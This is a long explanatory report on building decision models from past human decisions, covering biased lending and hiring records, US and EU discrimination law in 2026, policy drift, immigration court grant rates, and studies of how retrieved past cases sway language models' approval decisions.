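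Giving some borrowers extra weight to stand in for refused applicants can sometimes correct the test. It would fail here because no immigrant with a score of 60 or less ever got a loan, so the record contains no borrowers who could stand in for that group.

Kallus and Zhou also applied the idea to New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched people in the street. They trained a model on recorded stops to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that across the city's whole population, the rate would still be 11% for non-Hispanic white people, but 14–15% for Black people and 20% for white Hispanic people. For this estimate, they had to assume that the people police had not stopped resembled those they had stopped within the same precinct and racial group. That is doubtful when the data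 include an officer's reasons for suspicion, so the exact figures are less certain than the theorem.

### When a model chooses better than the people before it

Some models trained on biased records have still chosen better than people and given more opportunities to candidates the old process overlooked. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reports an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on several years of applications to predict who would receive a job offer. Over about a year, the model scored about 40,000 new applicants and selected about 800. The company guaranteed interviews to a randomly chosen half of these and left the rest to its usual screeners. The interviewers didn't know whether the model or a screener had selected each candidate.

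Applicants whom the model picked but the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer than applicants whom both picked. They were also 18% more likely to accept the offer, and were later 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Many were people the screeners tended to pass over, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and applicants with no work experience or no employee referral.

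Cowgill attributes this result to the screeners' inconsistency. Suppose a screener repeatedly chooses one of two applicants to interview. The stronger applicant would pass the interview with probability p₁ = 0.6 and the weaker with probability p₀ = 0.3, but the screener is prejudiced and chooses the stronger one only a fraction q of the time. The data record who received an offer but not who got an interview, so anyone the screener rejected counts as a failure. The success rate in the data is therefore qp₁ for stronger applicants and (1 − q)p₀ for weaker ones, and the model always picks the type of applicant with the higher rate.

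| Screener picks the stronger applicant | Recorded success, stronger | Recorded success, weaker | Interviews passed with the screener | Interviews passed with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | 42% | 60% |
| 20% of the time | 12% | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Never | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The model overcomes the prejudice when q is greater than p₀/(p₀ + p₁), which is one-third here. Below that, it makes matters worse, because it eliminates the occasional good choices the screener made by accident. A completely consistent screener passes on the prejudice intact, and the model then looks excellent when engineers test it on past data. The models that could reduce bias most tend to fit the old record badly, so an engineer looking for the closest fit could easily discard them.

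Much of this problem arises because the company didn't record who got an interview. If it had, its engineers could have compared pass rates among interviewed applicants alone. In the example, they would find 60% against 30%. Even a few accidental interviews with stronger applicants would be useful, but only if they were truly accidental. If the screener chose those applicants because of something impressive that isn't in the file, their results would make the rest of their group look better than it is.

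The explanation also requires a result that the prejudiced screener doesn't control. Interviewers can be prejudiced too, and Cowgill shows that if they mark one group down heavily enough, inconsistency among screeners won't help. In the example, that happens once interviewers wrongly fail more than half of the stronger applicants who should have passed. St George's trained its program only on the panel's gradings and had no later result to check them against. More inconsistency there would have lowered the agreement rate without making the program fairer.

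An employer can deliberately seek out applicants about whom it has little data, rather than rely on accidents. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested a model that does this, using applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. A standard model ranks applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model ranks them by an optimistic estimate of that chance, which is higher when the prediction is less certain. For example, it would rank someone whose chance of being hired is 25%, give or take 15 points, above someone with a chance of 30%, give or take two. It then updates its estimates using the result.

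| Who chooses the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models had a higher hiring rate than the recruiters, but the standard model more than halved the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploring model's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the standard model's, but it gave these applicants almost six times as large a share of interviews. It had no diversity target. Versions of the models without data on race, ethnicity or gender also selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

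These are estimates from past data, since the firm used neither model. Li and colleagues had to infer how applicants would have done if the recruiters had interviewed them. They had some reason for confidence, because recruiters saw little beyond the résumé and applicants picked by stricter recruiters did no better than those picked by lenient ones. But the firm's interviewers still decided who was hired, and only a small group of employees had performance ratings. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, which reports another field experiment, avoids part of this problem by following applicants into the wider labour market. Its AI assessments predicted applicants' later employment success substantially better than recruiters did, although other employers may share the same prejudices.

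If a model is biased, human reviewers may not catch it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations with advice from simulated AI models, some of which preferred one race. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, reports that reviewers followed biased advice 90% of the time. Volunteers in an experiment have less at stake than recruiters, but the finding fits what the commission saw at St George's, where many staff didn't know what the program contained.

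### What the law requires in late 2026

Discrimination law usually distinguishes between treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race, and using a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage. Americans call the second kind disparate impact. Such a rule can be unlawful even if nobody meant any harm, unless the institution has a good enough reason for it. The pooled model's rule about thin files could raise this issue. (US credit law protects national origin, and a rule that excludes recent immigrants may weigh more heavily on some origins than on others.)

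Regulation B, the US federal regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included an "effects test" since 1977. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect on July 21, removed it. According to KPMG, the rule says that the Act does not recognise disparate impact, but it keeps the ban on intentional discrimination. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already shifted to looking for direct evidence of intent. A model trained on old decisions may offer little such evidence, because its engineers may not have intended to discriminate and any officers who did may have left years ago.

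The change follows an April 2025 executive order that, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. NCLC, which represents opponents of the rule in court, argues that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a lawsuit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on October 29. It is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act. Mortgages also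 come under the Fair Housing Act, and in 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under that law.

States can go further than the federal government. Massachusetts included disparate impact in its case against the student lender Earnest, and New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

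That conflict is real for some remedies, including the separate cut-offs that Kallus and Zhou studied, because a lender has to know an applicant's group to apply them. It is weaker for others, since a lender could accept proof of rent payments from everyone with little credit history, or make trial loans to some applicants it knows little about, without considering anyone's race.

Disparate impact has a firmer basis in US hiring law because Congress wrote it into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Federal agencies can still stop pursuing such cases, which leaves more of them for rejected applicants to bring. But applicants might never know an employer had used an automated tool, as Rachel Goodman, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, pointed out to Dastin.

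The European Union's AI Act treats systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers' duties will include examining training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for those used in hiring and credit. Until then, employers and lenders in the EU must still obey its older laws against indirect discrimination, a concept similar to disparate impact.

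## When the institution's policy has changed

Even a fair and complete record can be out of date. Suppose the invented lender receives 500 thin files a year. It approved 40% of them in each of the first four years and 70% in the fifth. Over the five years it approved 1,150 of 2,500, or 46%, which doesn't match its rate in any single year. A model that is trained on all five years and returns the more likely answer still refuses every thin file, a year after the officers began approving most of them.

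If the officers keep approving 70%, the pooled rate after n years at the new level is

(4 × 40% + n × 70%) / (4 + n)

This equals 50% when n is 2, so the model needs more than two years of new decisions before it changes its answer. With ten years of old files, it would need more than five. If the model makes the decisions itself, its refusals enter the record and its answer may never change. Whether the lender should want a different answer depends on why approvals rose.

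### Four reasons for the same rise

Suppose officers A and B both approve every thin-file applicant who has a guarantor, meaning someone who promises to repay if the borrower can't. A approves half of the rest, and B approves none. One in five thin-file applicants has a guarantor, so A approves 60% of thin files and B approves 20%, as before.

Approvals could rise to 70% because more applicants now have guarantors. The lender could also have adopted a new policy, such as counting rent payments as credit history. Or B may have retired and been replaced by a more lenient officer, D. There may also have been policy drift, in which A and B became more lenient without anyone deciding that they should, perhaps because they noticed that few of their thin-file borrowers defaulted.

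| Reason for the rise | Officer A approves | Officer B or D approves | Approved among people without a guarantor | When approvals rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of applicants have guarantors | 60% → 80% | 20% → 60% | 25% → 25% | As the applicants change |
| New policy | 60% → 80% | 20% → 60% | 25% → 62.5% | On the policy's start date |
| D replaces B | 60% → 60% | 20% → 80% | 25% → 62.5% | When D arrives |
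| Drift | 60% → 80% | 20% → 60% | 25% → 62.5% | Gradually |

To find out whether the applicants changed, the lender can compare similar ones. If the approval rate for people without a guarantor is still 25%, its standard hasn't moved. With more kinds of applicant, it can split the change in the overall rate into two sums:

Σ (change in share × old approval rate) + Σ (new share × change in approval rate)

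Each sum runs over all the kinds of applicant. The first gives the effect of having different applicants, and the second the effect of treating them differently. When the share with guarantors rises by 40 points, the first sum is 0.4 × 100% − 0.4 × 25%, or 30 points, and the second is zero. The method works only for facts in the file. If nobody had recorded guarantors, this change in the applicants would look like a change in the standard.

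A staff list and each officer's decisions over time would reveal the effect of D's arrival, because A's rate would stay at 60%. Distinguishing a new policy from drift requires dated rules. If both officers' rates jump in the month a new manual takes effect, the manual is the likely cause. This evidence can mislead too, because managers sometimes write a rule to match what staff already do, and staff sometimes ignore a new rule. Several causes can also operate at once.

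If only the applicants changed, the lender can keep using all five years, provided the model's inputs include whether each applicant has a guarantor. If the lender adopted a new policy, it should want the model to follow that policy. D's arrival creates another disagreement between officers for the lender to settle. Drift is harder to deal with, because it can be a sign of learning or of carelessness.

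An experiment on kidney allocation shows why choices alone can't settle whether a changed decision reflects a change in values or just noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each person made 60 choices per session, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons came up repeatedly. On average, people changed their answers to these repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

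Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired, their earlier choices are the better guide to their values, but if they had worked out what mattered most to them, the later choices are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that an AI system's builders would need to know people's reasons, which a list of choices doesn't contain. Loan officers have more practice than these participants, but their standards can also shift over the years.

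### How much of the past to forget

Once the lender knows that its policy has changed, the obvious remedy is to discard the older files. This works well for common kinds of case and badly for rare ones. The table shows the typical error if the lender estimates its new approval rate, which is 70%, from the newest year alone or from all five years. (It assumes that the policy changed in the same way for every kind of thin file.)

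| Thin files of this kind per year | Typical error, newest year only | Typical error, all five years |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 points | 24 points |
| 10 | 14 points | 25 points |
| 2 | 32 points | 28 points |

With all five years of files, most of the error comes from the old policy, whereas with one year it comes from chance. Adding more files of the same age doesn't reduce the error from the old policy. For a kind of applicant that the lender sees only twice a year, the error from chance is so large that including the outdated files slightly improves the estimate. Old files are also more useful when the policy has changed less. If approvals had risen only from 40% to 50%, then for a kind of applicant with ten files a year, using all five years instead of one would reduce the typical error from 16 points to 11.

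A compromise is to keep every file but give older files less weight. If each year counts half as much as the one after it, the lender's weighted approval rate after one year of the new policy is 55%, so the model already approves thin files. The estimate is about as precise as one from 2.8 full years of files. Someone still has to choose how quickly the weights fall. Keswani and colleagues note that favouring recent choices makes sense if people have changed their minds, but not if their choices are just noisy.

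Knowing what the new policy covers helps more than any general formula for forgetting old decisions. If the policy changed only the treatment of thin files, the lender can keep all five years of decisions on long files. For rare kinds of thin file, it can ask its officers to decide some old cases again under the new policy. This takes their time, but it produces current labels for kinds of cases that might not come up again for years.

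### Estimating how priorities changed

An analyst can try to estimate what mattered to the decision-makers at each point in the record, instead of choosing a window of time. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) develops a method for this and applies it to liver transplants in the United States.

A contextual bandit is a problem in which someone faces a series of cases, chooses an option in each, and learns only from the results of the options they chose. The inverse problem is to infer from these choices what the person believed when making each one.

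For each donated liver, the analyst sees facts about the patients who were waiting and which of them received it. The analyst doesn't see what the deciders believed or how satisfied they were with the result. The method gives each patient a score, w·x, which is a weighted total of the facts like the one GRADE used. The chance that patient a receives the liver is then

P(a) = exp(β w·xₐ) / Σ exp(β w·x)

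where the sum runs over all the patients considered. This is the earlier formula for approving or refusing a loan, extended to more than two options, and β again measures consistency.

The new part is that the weights can change. At decision t the deciders have a belief bₜ about how much each fact should count, and the weights they use, wₜ, vary randomly around it. The belief itself moves in small random steps:

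bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + small random change

Large steps are possible but unlikely, so the method infers one only when the choices strongly support it. A computer starts with a guess, then repeatedly draws a path of beliefs that fits the current weights, followed by new weights that fit both the path and the actual choices. After many rounds, it averages the paths to get the estimate. Because neighbouring beliefs are likely to be similar, each decision also provides information about the periods just before and after it.

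A second version assumes that deciders learn from results in the way probability theory recommends. The computer then also has to infer how good each result seemed to them, since the record doesn't include this. This version can estimate what the deciders were gradually learning to aim for, but it needs stronger assumptions. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar used the first version for the real transplant data.

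Hüyük and colleagues took a random sample of 2,500 transplants from records covering 1995 to 2020, and compared each recipient with two other patients who were waiting at the time. Their method used eight facts, including three blood tests. Creatinine indicates how well the kidneys work, INR how slowly the blood clots, and bilirubin how well the liver clears waste. In 2002 the allocation system began using the MELD score, which combines the three tests to measure how sick a patient is. They compared the estimated importance of each test with this change and later ones.

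| Estimated change | What was happening |
|---|---|
| Creatinine and INR gain importance in the 2000s | MELD gives them the most weight from 2002 |
| Both lose importance towards the end of the decade | More patients get extra priority for conditions such as liver cancer |
| Both gain importance again from 2015 | A new cap limits that extra priority |
| Bilirubin gains importance only from about 2008 | No clear matching event |

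The computer had no information about these events, so the agreement is encouraging. It is most convincing for 2002, because creatinine and INR had been the least important of the eight facts in 2000 and MELD weighted them heavily. Bilirubin should have become more important too, but its weight in MELD is only about a third of INR's, which may have made its effect harder to detect. Hüyük and colleagues warn against running the method first and then looking for events to explain whatever trends appear.

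The dip before 2015 also shows how easy the curves are to misread. Liver cancer was not among the eight facts, so when more cancer patients received priority, the blood tests predicted the choices less well. This doesn't mean that anyone thought the tests mattered less. The word "belief" can also mislead, because the same curve could result from doctors learning from experience or following a new national rule. The method can help date a change, but the analyst still needs rules and staff records to explain it.

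Simulations, where the true priorities are known, show how the method compares with fixed windows. In one, priorities never changed. In another, deciders first favoured patients who had waited longest, then followed MELD, and later switched back. Lower numbers mean smaller errors, and numbers are comparable only within a column.

| How the analyst used the decisions | No change, 500 decisions | Two sudden changes, 2,500 decisions |
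|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.25 | 1.16 |
| Five equal windows | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Ten equal windows | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Each decision separately | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| Five windows, split where priorities seem to change | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Gradually changing beliefs | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Dividing the record into windows helps a great deal when the policy has changed, unless the windows are too small, but it hurts when the policy has stayed the same. Letting beliefs change gradually did well in both cases, although for sudden changes it was no better than five well-placed windows. A lender that knows the date of its new policy could therefore probably do about as well by splitting its record at that date.

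### Which year represents the US immigration courts?

US immigration judges decide whether people who fear persecution in their home countries can stay. Their courts belong to the Justice Department, so the government can replace the judges as well as change the rules they apply. Approval rates have swung widely. The table uses the yearly counts in EOIR's *Asylum Decisions* (2025). (EOIR, the Executive Office for Immigration Review, runs the courts. Its fiscal years begin in October.)

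| Fiscal year | Grants | Denials | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,077 | 8,786 | 47.9% |
| 2016 | 8,650 | 11,689 | 42.5% |
| 2017 | 10,524 | 17,575 | 37.5% |
| 2018 | 13,134 | 26,499 | 33.1% |
| 2019 | 18,864 | 45,296 | 29.4% |
| 2020 | 14,570 | 41,474 | 26.0% |
| 2021 | 7,403 | 14,118 | 34.4% |
| 2022 | 22,502 | 26,489 | 45.9% |
| 2023 | 32,069 | 34,630 | 48.1% |
| 2024 | 32,384 | 38,526 | 45.7% |
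| 2025 | 26,545 | 82,263 | 24.4% |

The rate then fell to 8.8% in the first half of fiscal 2026, according to agency data reported in The New American's *Trump Admin Ends “Era of Amnesty” in Immigration Courts*. By June 2026 it was 5.5%, according to *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) by TRAC, a nonpartisan research project that tracks court records.

These rates leave out applications that ended without a grant or a denial. The courts closed 51,446 applications as abandoned in 2025, up from 18,436 the year before. Grants fell only from 12% to 10% of all closed applications. Someone building a training set would have to decide whether an abandoned application is evidence of the court's standard.

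All four kinds of change may have contributed to the fall. Two sets of rules affect people who arrived at the southern border. A Biden administration rule bars from asylum most of those who came between May 2023 and May 2025 without making an appointment through a phone app. Under the Trump administration, agreements with other countries let judges send applicants there instead of hearing their claims. The Asylumist's *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026), an article by an asylum lawyer, suggests that these rules are the main causes, but notes that no data separate denials under these rules from other denials. A federal court struck down the appointment rule in May 2026, and the dispute continues.

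The judges have changed as well. TRAC counts 279 who were dismissed or resigned in fiscal 2025 and 2026, equal to 38% of those serving at the end of fiscal 2024. Of the 743 judges deciding asylum cases in 2026, only 43% were serving before President Trump returned to office. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that the administration removed judges with high grant rates. At the end of 2025 the courts had 557 permanent judges, 178 below their peak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EOIR Immigration Judge Staffing Issues* (2026). EOIR (2026) later announced that it had hired more than 300 judges in fiscal 2026, a record.

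The arrival of new judges can't explain the whole fall, because the judges who stayed also became stricter. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. These judges had new rules to apply and may have feared for their jobs, so the change isn't necessarily drift. They are also a selected group, because the administration had dismissed some of their colleagues.

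The applicants also differ from year to year. The Asylumist argues that many people with weak claims entered under President Biden and are only now reaching their hearings. In July 2026, a new rule began letting asylum officers, who decide some applications outside the courts, pass more of them to immigration judges. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration has undercut the U.S. asylum program* (2026) reports that this could involve hundreds of thousands of cases. A rule about another office's work may therefore change the mix of applicants in next year's court record.

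The date of a policy change can also be hard to identify. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) found that the monthly grant rate fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% a year later, with no visible break when the presidency changed hands in January. An analyst who split the record at the inauguration would group the early part of the decline with the old policy.

The grant rate across all years in the table is 36%. The yearly rate came within three points of that only in 2017, 2018 and 2021, when it was moving from one level to another. The latest months are the best guide to what the courts will do next, but a model that predicted refusal in every case would have been right about 94% of the time in June 2026 without learning what makes a claim strong. The 2023 files contain far more grants to learn from, though many come from judges who have left and from cases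 that newer rules would bar.

The most recent files aren't always the closest to current law. In 2014 the Board of Immigration Appeals accepted that domestic violence could support an asylum claim. The U.S. Attorney General's *Matter of S-S-F-M-* (2025) recounts that an attorney general in President Trump's first term overruled that decision and another restored it in 2021. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *AG Bondi issues Matter of S-S-F-M-* (2025), the 2025 ruling brought back the stricter standard, which largely rejects such claims. For these claims, a file from 2019 reflects today's standard better than one from 2023, so a model that forgot the older files first would lose the more relevant ones.

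The courts may not have applied a single standard in any year. TRAC's 2025 report found that over about six years one San Francisco judge had granted 97.1% of asylum claims and another 4.8%. People also disagree about which period was the aberration. In a statement quoted by Michigan Public, the administration says it replaced "activist judges" with "professionals committed to enforcing the law". Matt Joseph, a former asylum officer who now works for an advocacy group, calls its policies "a concerted attack on asylum from all fronts". A builder who trains on decisions from 2023 or from 2026 is in effect choosing between these views, and can't use the approval rates to determine which choice is right.

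A system that advises on individual cases would do better to sort past decisions by the rules that governed them. It can then use files from several years together, as long as the applicants entered under the same conditions and the judges applied the same legal standard. The public figures can't be sorted this way because they don't separate people who arrived at the border from those who came with a visa.

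### When an older rule still applies

A model trained on a long record tends to keep applying the old policy after it changes. Language models can also make the opposite mistake by applying the newest rule to cases it doesn't cover. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code had replaced several older laws in 2021, but many disputes that reached the courts afterwards had begun earlier.

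A law generally doesn't apply to events from before it took effect. Someone who guaranteed a loan in 2016 could not have taken account of rules that didn't exist yet, so if the dispute reaches court in 2023, the older law usually governs the guarantee. The new law may still apply in some cases, for example if it fills a gap in the old one or protects people's rights better. A judge therefore has to work out which events matter legally, when they happened and whether an exception applies.

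The researchers chose equal numbers of judgments based on the old laws and on the new code. They gave nine language models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and asked which legal provisions applied and in which version. The score is the number of provisions the model identified in the correct version, divided by the number selected by the model, the court or both. For example, if the court applied two old provisions and the model chose one of them plus an irrelevant one, the model would score one-third.

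With reasoning on, all nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new code and below 0.25 on cases under the older laws. After adjustment for the number of provisions in each case, 69% to 94% of errors, depending on the model, came from citing the new code where an old law applied. The reverse mistake accounted for at most 14%.

The models mostly answered questions about the law correctly. When Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked whether it came from the code or an older law, the models were right at least 88% of the time. They also scored above 80% on questions about when each version applies. More reasoning didn't reliably help. The best score on old-law cases without a hint was 0.29, from a fairly small model with its reasoning mode turned off.

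Hints about the timing of laws helped more. With a weak hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases rose from under 0.15 to about 0.5, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from about 0.02 to a little over 0.1. Newer models may do better. The test also contains more old-law cases than most courts will see in the years after 2021, so the average error in everyday use should be smaller, but that would not help a person whose case still falls under the older law.

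The lender can face the same problem. Suppose it adopts stricter rules on July 1 and promises to judge earlier applications by the old ones. Someone who applied on June 20 and gets a decision on July 10 is entitled to the old rules, but a system that reads only the current manual would apply the new ones. If a customer complains in 2026 about a refusal in 2023, the reviewer needs the 2023 policy to tell whether the officer followed it. The lender should therefore keep its old manuals, record the application date and policy version in each file, and write down which cases each new rule covers.

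## Language models that are shown past decisions

When a lender changes its policy, it has to retrain any model that learned from its old files. If a language model instead looks up old files each time it decides a case, the lender only has to remove the files that no longer apply. Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals looks up past cases this way, and software companies now sell similar systems to businesses.

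### Looking cases up instead of training on them

In the 1990s, computer scientists used the name case-based reasoning for programs that found solved problems similar to a new one, reused their solutions and revised whatever didn't fit. In the current version, software searches past cases and adds the closest few to the language model's prompt, along with the written policy and the new case. Without being retrained, the model then writes a decision and usually a short reason.

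The search can look for shared words, or it can turn each file into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and look for similar lists. *Decision Context* (2026) compares several designs for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. In the simplest design, the software cuts old records into pieces, searches them both ways and adds the best matches to the agent's instructions.

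A model needs more reasoning to apply a policy it has just read than to apply one it was trained on. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a Korean business assistant on both kinds of policy. They detected no gain in accuracy on familiar policies when the model reasoned before deciding. On 300 constructed cases under unfamiliar policies, reasoning raised the share of correct actions by about 15 to 17 percentage points.

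Suppose the invented lender's system finds the three most similar files and follows the majority decision. The officers approved 40% of thin files. If the three files are in effect a random draw from these, there is a 35% chance that at least two are approvals and the system approves the applicant. For long files, the chance is 90%. The pooled model approved no thin files and every long one, so this system comes much closer to the officers' overall rates. But an applicant's result now depends on which officer's files the search returns. The chance of approval is 65% if all three are thin files decided by officer A, compared with 10% if officer B decided them.

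The system's own decisions can make this worse if the lender adds them to the store. Suppose the search always returns the three most recent thin files. There is a 65% chance that at least two of the first three were refusals. If so, the system refuses the next applicant with a thin file, that refusal counts against the one after, and the system never approves a thin file again.

### The market for decision traces

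Much of the recent commercial interest comes from an essay that the venture capital firm Foundation Capital published in December 2025. The firm argued that business software records what a company decided but rarely why. Its follow-up, *Context graphs, one month in*, calls the missing records "decision traces". A trace would show which exceptions applied, which precedent mattered, and who approved the decision and why. A searchable collection of linked traces is a "context graph", and the firm believes context graphs will define the next generation of business software.

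Foundation Capital has money at stake, since at least five companies in its portfolio are building these stores. *We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years*, by an analyst at the technology research firm Forrester, reports that other vendors rushed to position themselves after the essay. It also argues that the idea isn't new, because many disciplines had already been building parts of such a graph.

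The database company Neo4j promotes consistency as a benefit. Its *What are decision traces in a context graph?* describes an agent that receives a refund request, finds the trace of an earlier request with the same details, and gives the same answer. This is useful if the earlier answer was right, but if it was wrong, the agent repeats the mistake in later cases like it.

Some critics told Foundation Capital that software can record what people did but not why they did it. Ashu Garg, a partner at the firm, largely agrees, but thinks software can infer the reasons from patterns over time. This may be difficult. In the same piece, Garg describes a company that always gives healthcare customers an extra 10% discount because their purchasing process is so slow. He thinks agents should follow this policy rather than try to improve it. But the pattern of discounts would look the same if the company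 gave them because healthcare customers rarely leave. An agent would need to know the real reason to decide whether a healthcare customer with a fast purchasing process should get the discount.

*Agentic Context Management* (2026) expects stores of this kind to become important but lists serious obstacles. Companies don't record most of their decisions, the reasons they do record are often justifications written afterwards, and it is hard to tell when a newer decision has replaced an older one. Foundation Capital also treats this last problem as unsolved, giving the example of a pricing exception granted three years ago under a different finance chief, which may no longer be a good guide. *DNative-Twin* (2026) proposes that the store keep the policy version and the other details a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision, but these details wouldn't show whether the decision still applies.

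*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* proposes storing individual rules instead of whole documents or cases. Each entry states when a rule applies, what it requires, why it exists and where it came from. Software checks every proposed entry for duplicates and conflicts, and a person responsible for that area approves it. In a small test, agents handled each of ten purchase requests four times under an invented company's rules.

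| What the agent could consult | Correct with GPT-4.1 | Correct with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company documents | 30% | 30% |
| The five most similar document passages | 70% | 80% |
| Stored rules | 88% | 95% |

Searching by similarity failed when the rule that mattered didn't resemble the request. For example, when an employee asked for notebooks without naming a cost centre, the search missed the finance policy that required one for every purchase, because the policy didn't mention notebooks. The stored rules also caused mistakes, mostly refusals of acceptable requests, because the software had written one rule too broadly. All the rules came from policy documents, so the test doesn't show how well such a memory would learn from past decisions.

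### What a recorded decision does to the next one

A past case contains facts and a decision, and either can influence a language model. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, separated the two influences. They paraphrased nine public policies on refunds, warranties and similar claims, from organisations including Airbnb, Apple and the US tax agency, and wrote 310 requests with help from an AI assistant. They kept the 65 close calls, which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes refused in four tries.

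For each request, the researchers also wrote near-copies with a few facts changed. Under the policy, three of these clearly should be approved and three clearly should be refused. The researchers then showed the model three near-copies as past cases and varied the decision recorded on them. Three people who had not helped write the materials judged 70 of the near-copies using only the policy, and their consensus matched the intended decision every time.

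In one request, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water in a rented apartment runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. DeepSeek approved this request in three of six tries when it saw no past cases. The researchers then showed it three past cases with weaker complaints, such as one about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. DeepSeek approved the hot-water request in none of six tries when told that Airbnb had refused those complaints, and in all six when told that Airbnb had approved them.

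The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate across all 65 requests. Without any past cases, the rate was 51.5%.

| Decision recorded on the three past cases | Facts called for approval | Facts called for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 33.6 points in the first column and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. In each comparison, the written policy and the facts of the new request stayed the same. Approvals rose under all nine policies.

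Instructions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In a separate run, the effect was 39.0 points without any added instruction. It fell to 21.8 when the researchers warned the model that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly and told it to decide by the written criteria, and to 29.1 when they told it not to rely on past decisions at all. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering also left some of the effect, which was 37.5 points with reasoning and 55.1 without in a test with six fictional policies.

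Yao and colleagues repeated the main test on three Claude and three GPT models.

| Model | Change in approvals when recorded decisions change from deny to approve | Change when facts change from deserving refusal to deserving approval, with no decisions shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 points | −23.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
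| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not detected) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not detected) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not detected) | −27.2 |

Opus and Sol, the largest models in their families, didn't follow the recorded decisions. With a second set of near-copies, which differed from the request only on the point that made it doubtful, Sol moved 7.9 points in the opposite direction. Recorded decisions can still affect a model whose average shift is near zero. In that second set, recorded approvals made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

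### Why past cases can push the other way

The last column of the table is negative for every model. When the past cases showed no decisions, a request was approved less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved refusal. In the Airbnb example, DeepSeek refused the refund every time when the past cases involved a cancelled stay, a winter week without hot water or no running water at all, and it described ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience. It approved the refund every time when the past case was the complaint about the shower head, because the same problem seemed serious in comparison.

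Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may treat whatever the stronger cases have and the request lacks as important, even if it isn't important under the policy. Or strong cases may raise the standard the model applies, as a good essay can make the next one in the pile seem worse. The results are consistent with both. Cases can therefore still influence a model after the old decisions are removed from the store, and even the models least swayed by recorded decisions were affected by the contrast with stronger cases.

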